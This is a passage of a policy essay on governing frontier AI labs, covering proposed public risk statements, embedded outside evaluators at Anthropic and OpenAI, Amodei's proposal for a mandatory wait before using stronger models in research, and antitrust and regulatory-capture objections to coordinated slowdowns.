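In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic describes harms mainly as damage to itself. He is a dean at Tufts University and keeps a register of 103 AI risks that records who bore the harm. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

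Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harm to everyone else. For example, Anthropic would have to explain who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, but he says Anthropic has so far described its efforts and not the results. The statement would make harm to outsiders harder to ignore, but it wouldn't give them the power to stop a release.

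### Evaluators inside the labs

Both labs have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to that of its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

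| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | They publish independently |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced |

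Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI set out its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

Comparing outside evaluators to bank examiners makes the labs seem more closely supervised than they are. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but it can't stop Anthropic from releasing it. The timing of reports therefore matters as much as the right to publish them. If OpenAI asked for a three-month delay and the evaluators agreed, a warning could appear after customers were already using the model.

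Embedded evaluators could still reduce the pressure on staff that Karnofsky described. An employee who concludes that a model is dangerous is in a stronger position if METR has seen the same evidence and can publish it. But evaluators don't reduce the cost of acting on that conclusion. They also depend on the labs for access, which could make them reluctant to publish harsh criticism unless a law guaranteed that access.

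### Slowing all the labs together

Anthropic has ruled out slowing down alone, but it has postponed a training run, so it will accept some delays. thezvi notes that it will also accept embedded evaluators without waiting for other labs to do the same. Fried and Reiter give a reason to doubt that one cautious company can achieve much: rivals without mission guardians would rush to take the profits it gave up.

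In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed legislation covering all frontier labs. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. A lab that built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

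The wait addresses the fear that a lab will fall behind its rival if it stops to test. Suppose two labs each finish a much stronger model on 1 March. If only one of them spends 90 days testing its model before using it for research, the other gets three months of faster research first. If both have to wait, they start at the end of May and neither gains on the other. A lab's leaders who found a serious problem could then work on it without worrying that every week they spent helped their rival.

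The wait would do less to reduce pressure from customers. Amodei's proposal applies to using a model to build its successor, so a lab might still hurry to sell the model during those 90 days. Mandatory testing before release would reduce that pressure more directly, because no lab could win customers by skipping the tests.

A law of this kind would be hard to write and enforce. Labs could split one large improvement into several small ones so that no single model counted as "much stronger". They could also secretly use a model for research, although embedded evaluators would make that riskier. And an American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs, so it would reduce the American lead unless other countries adopted similar rules.

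The power to block training goes further, because it would let someone outside the lab stop a project that its founders, board and shareholders all wanted. But officials could use it to punish a lab they disliked, and a district court has already found that the government retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. Clear legal standards and quick access to the courts would reduce that risk.

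### Antitrust and "regulatory capture"

Labs could also agree to slow down, but competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him. Chatbot subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

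Public statements in favour of the same policy don't prove that companies made a deal, so the subscribers will probably need stronger evidence. But the suit gives the labs' lawyers a reason to discourage even useful conversations, such as one about how long to test a dangerous kind of model.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance. Guidance would make talks less risky, but companies would still have a commercial reason to break any resulting agreement.

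Legislation largely avoids the antitrust problem, because labs that each obey a law aren't conspiring, and American law generally protects companies that lobby for one together. But Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping regulation to benefit themselves.

The leading labs could benefit from shared rules because they can afford large compliance teams, while a smaller competitor might not be able to. A compulsory wait before release could also protect the leader from a challenger whose new model would otherwise help it catch up.

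But the wait would apply only to labs that build much stronger models, so it would mostly slow the companies asking for it. How far Sacks is right would depend on the details of the law. A law that exempted developers well behind the frontier would be a poor way to keep out new competitors, but his objection would be much stronger if every small developer had to pay for the same assessments as Anthropic.
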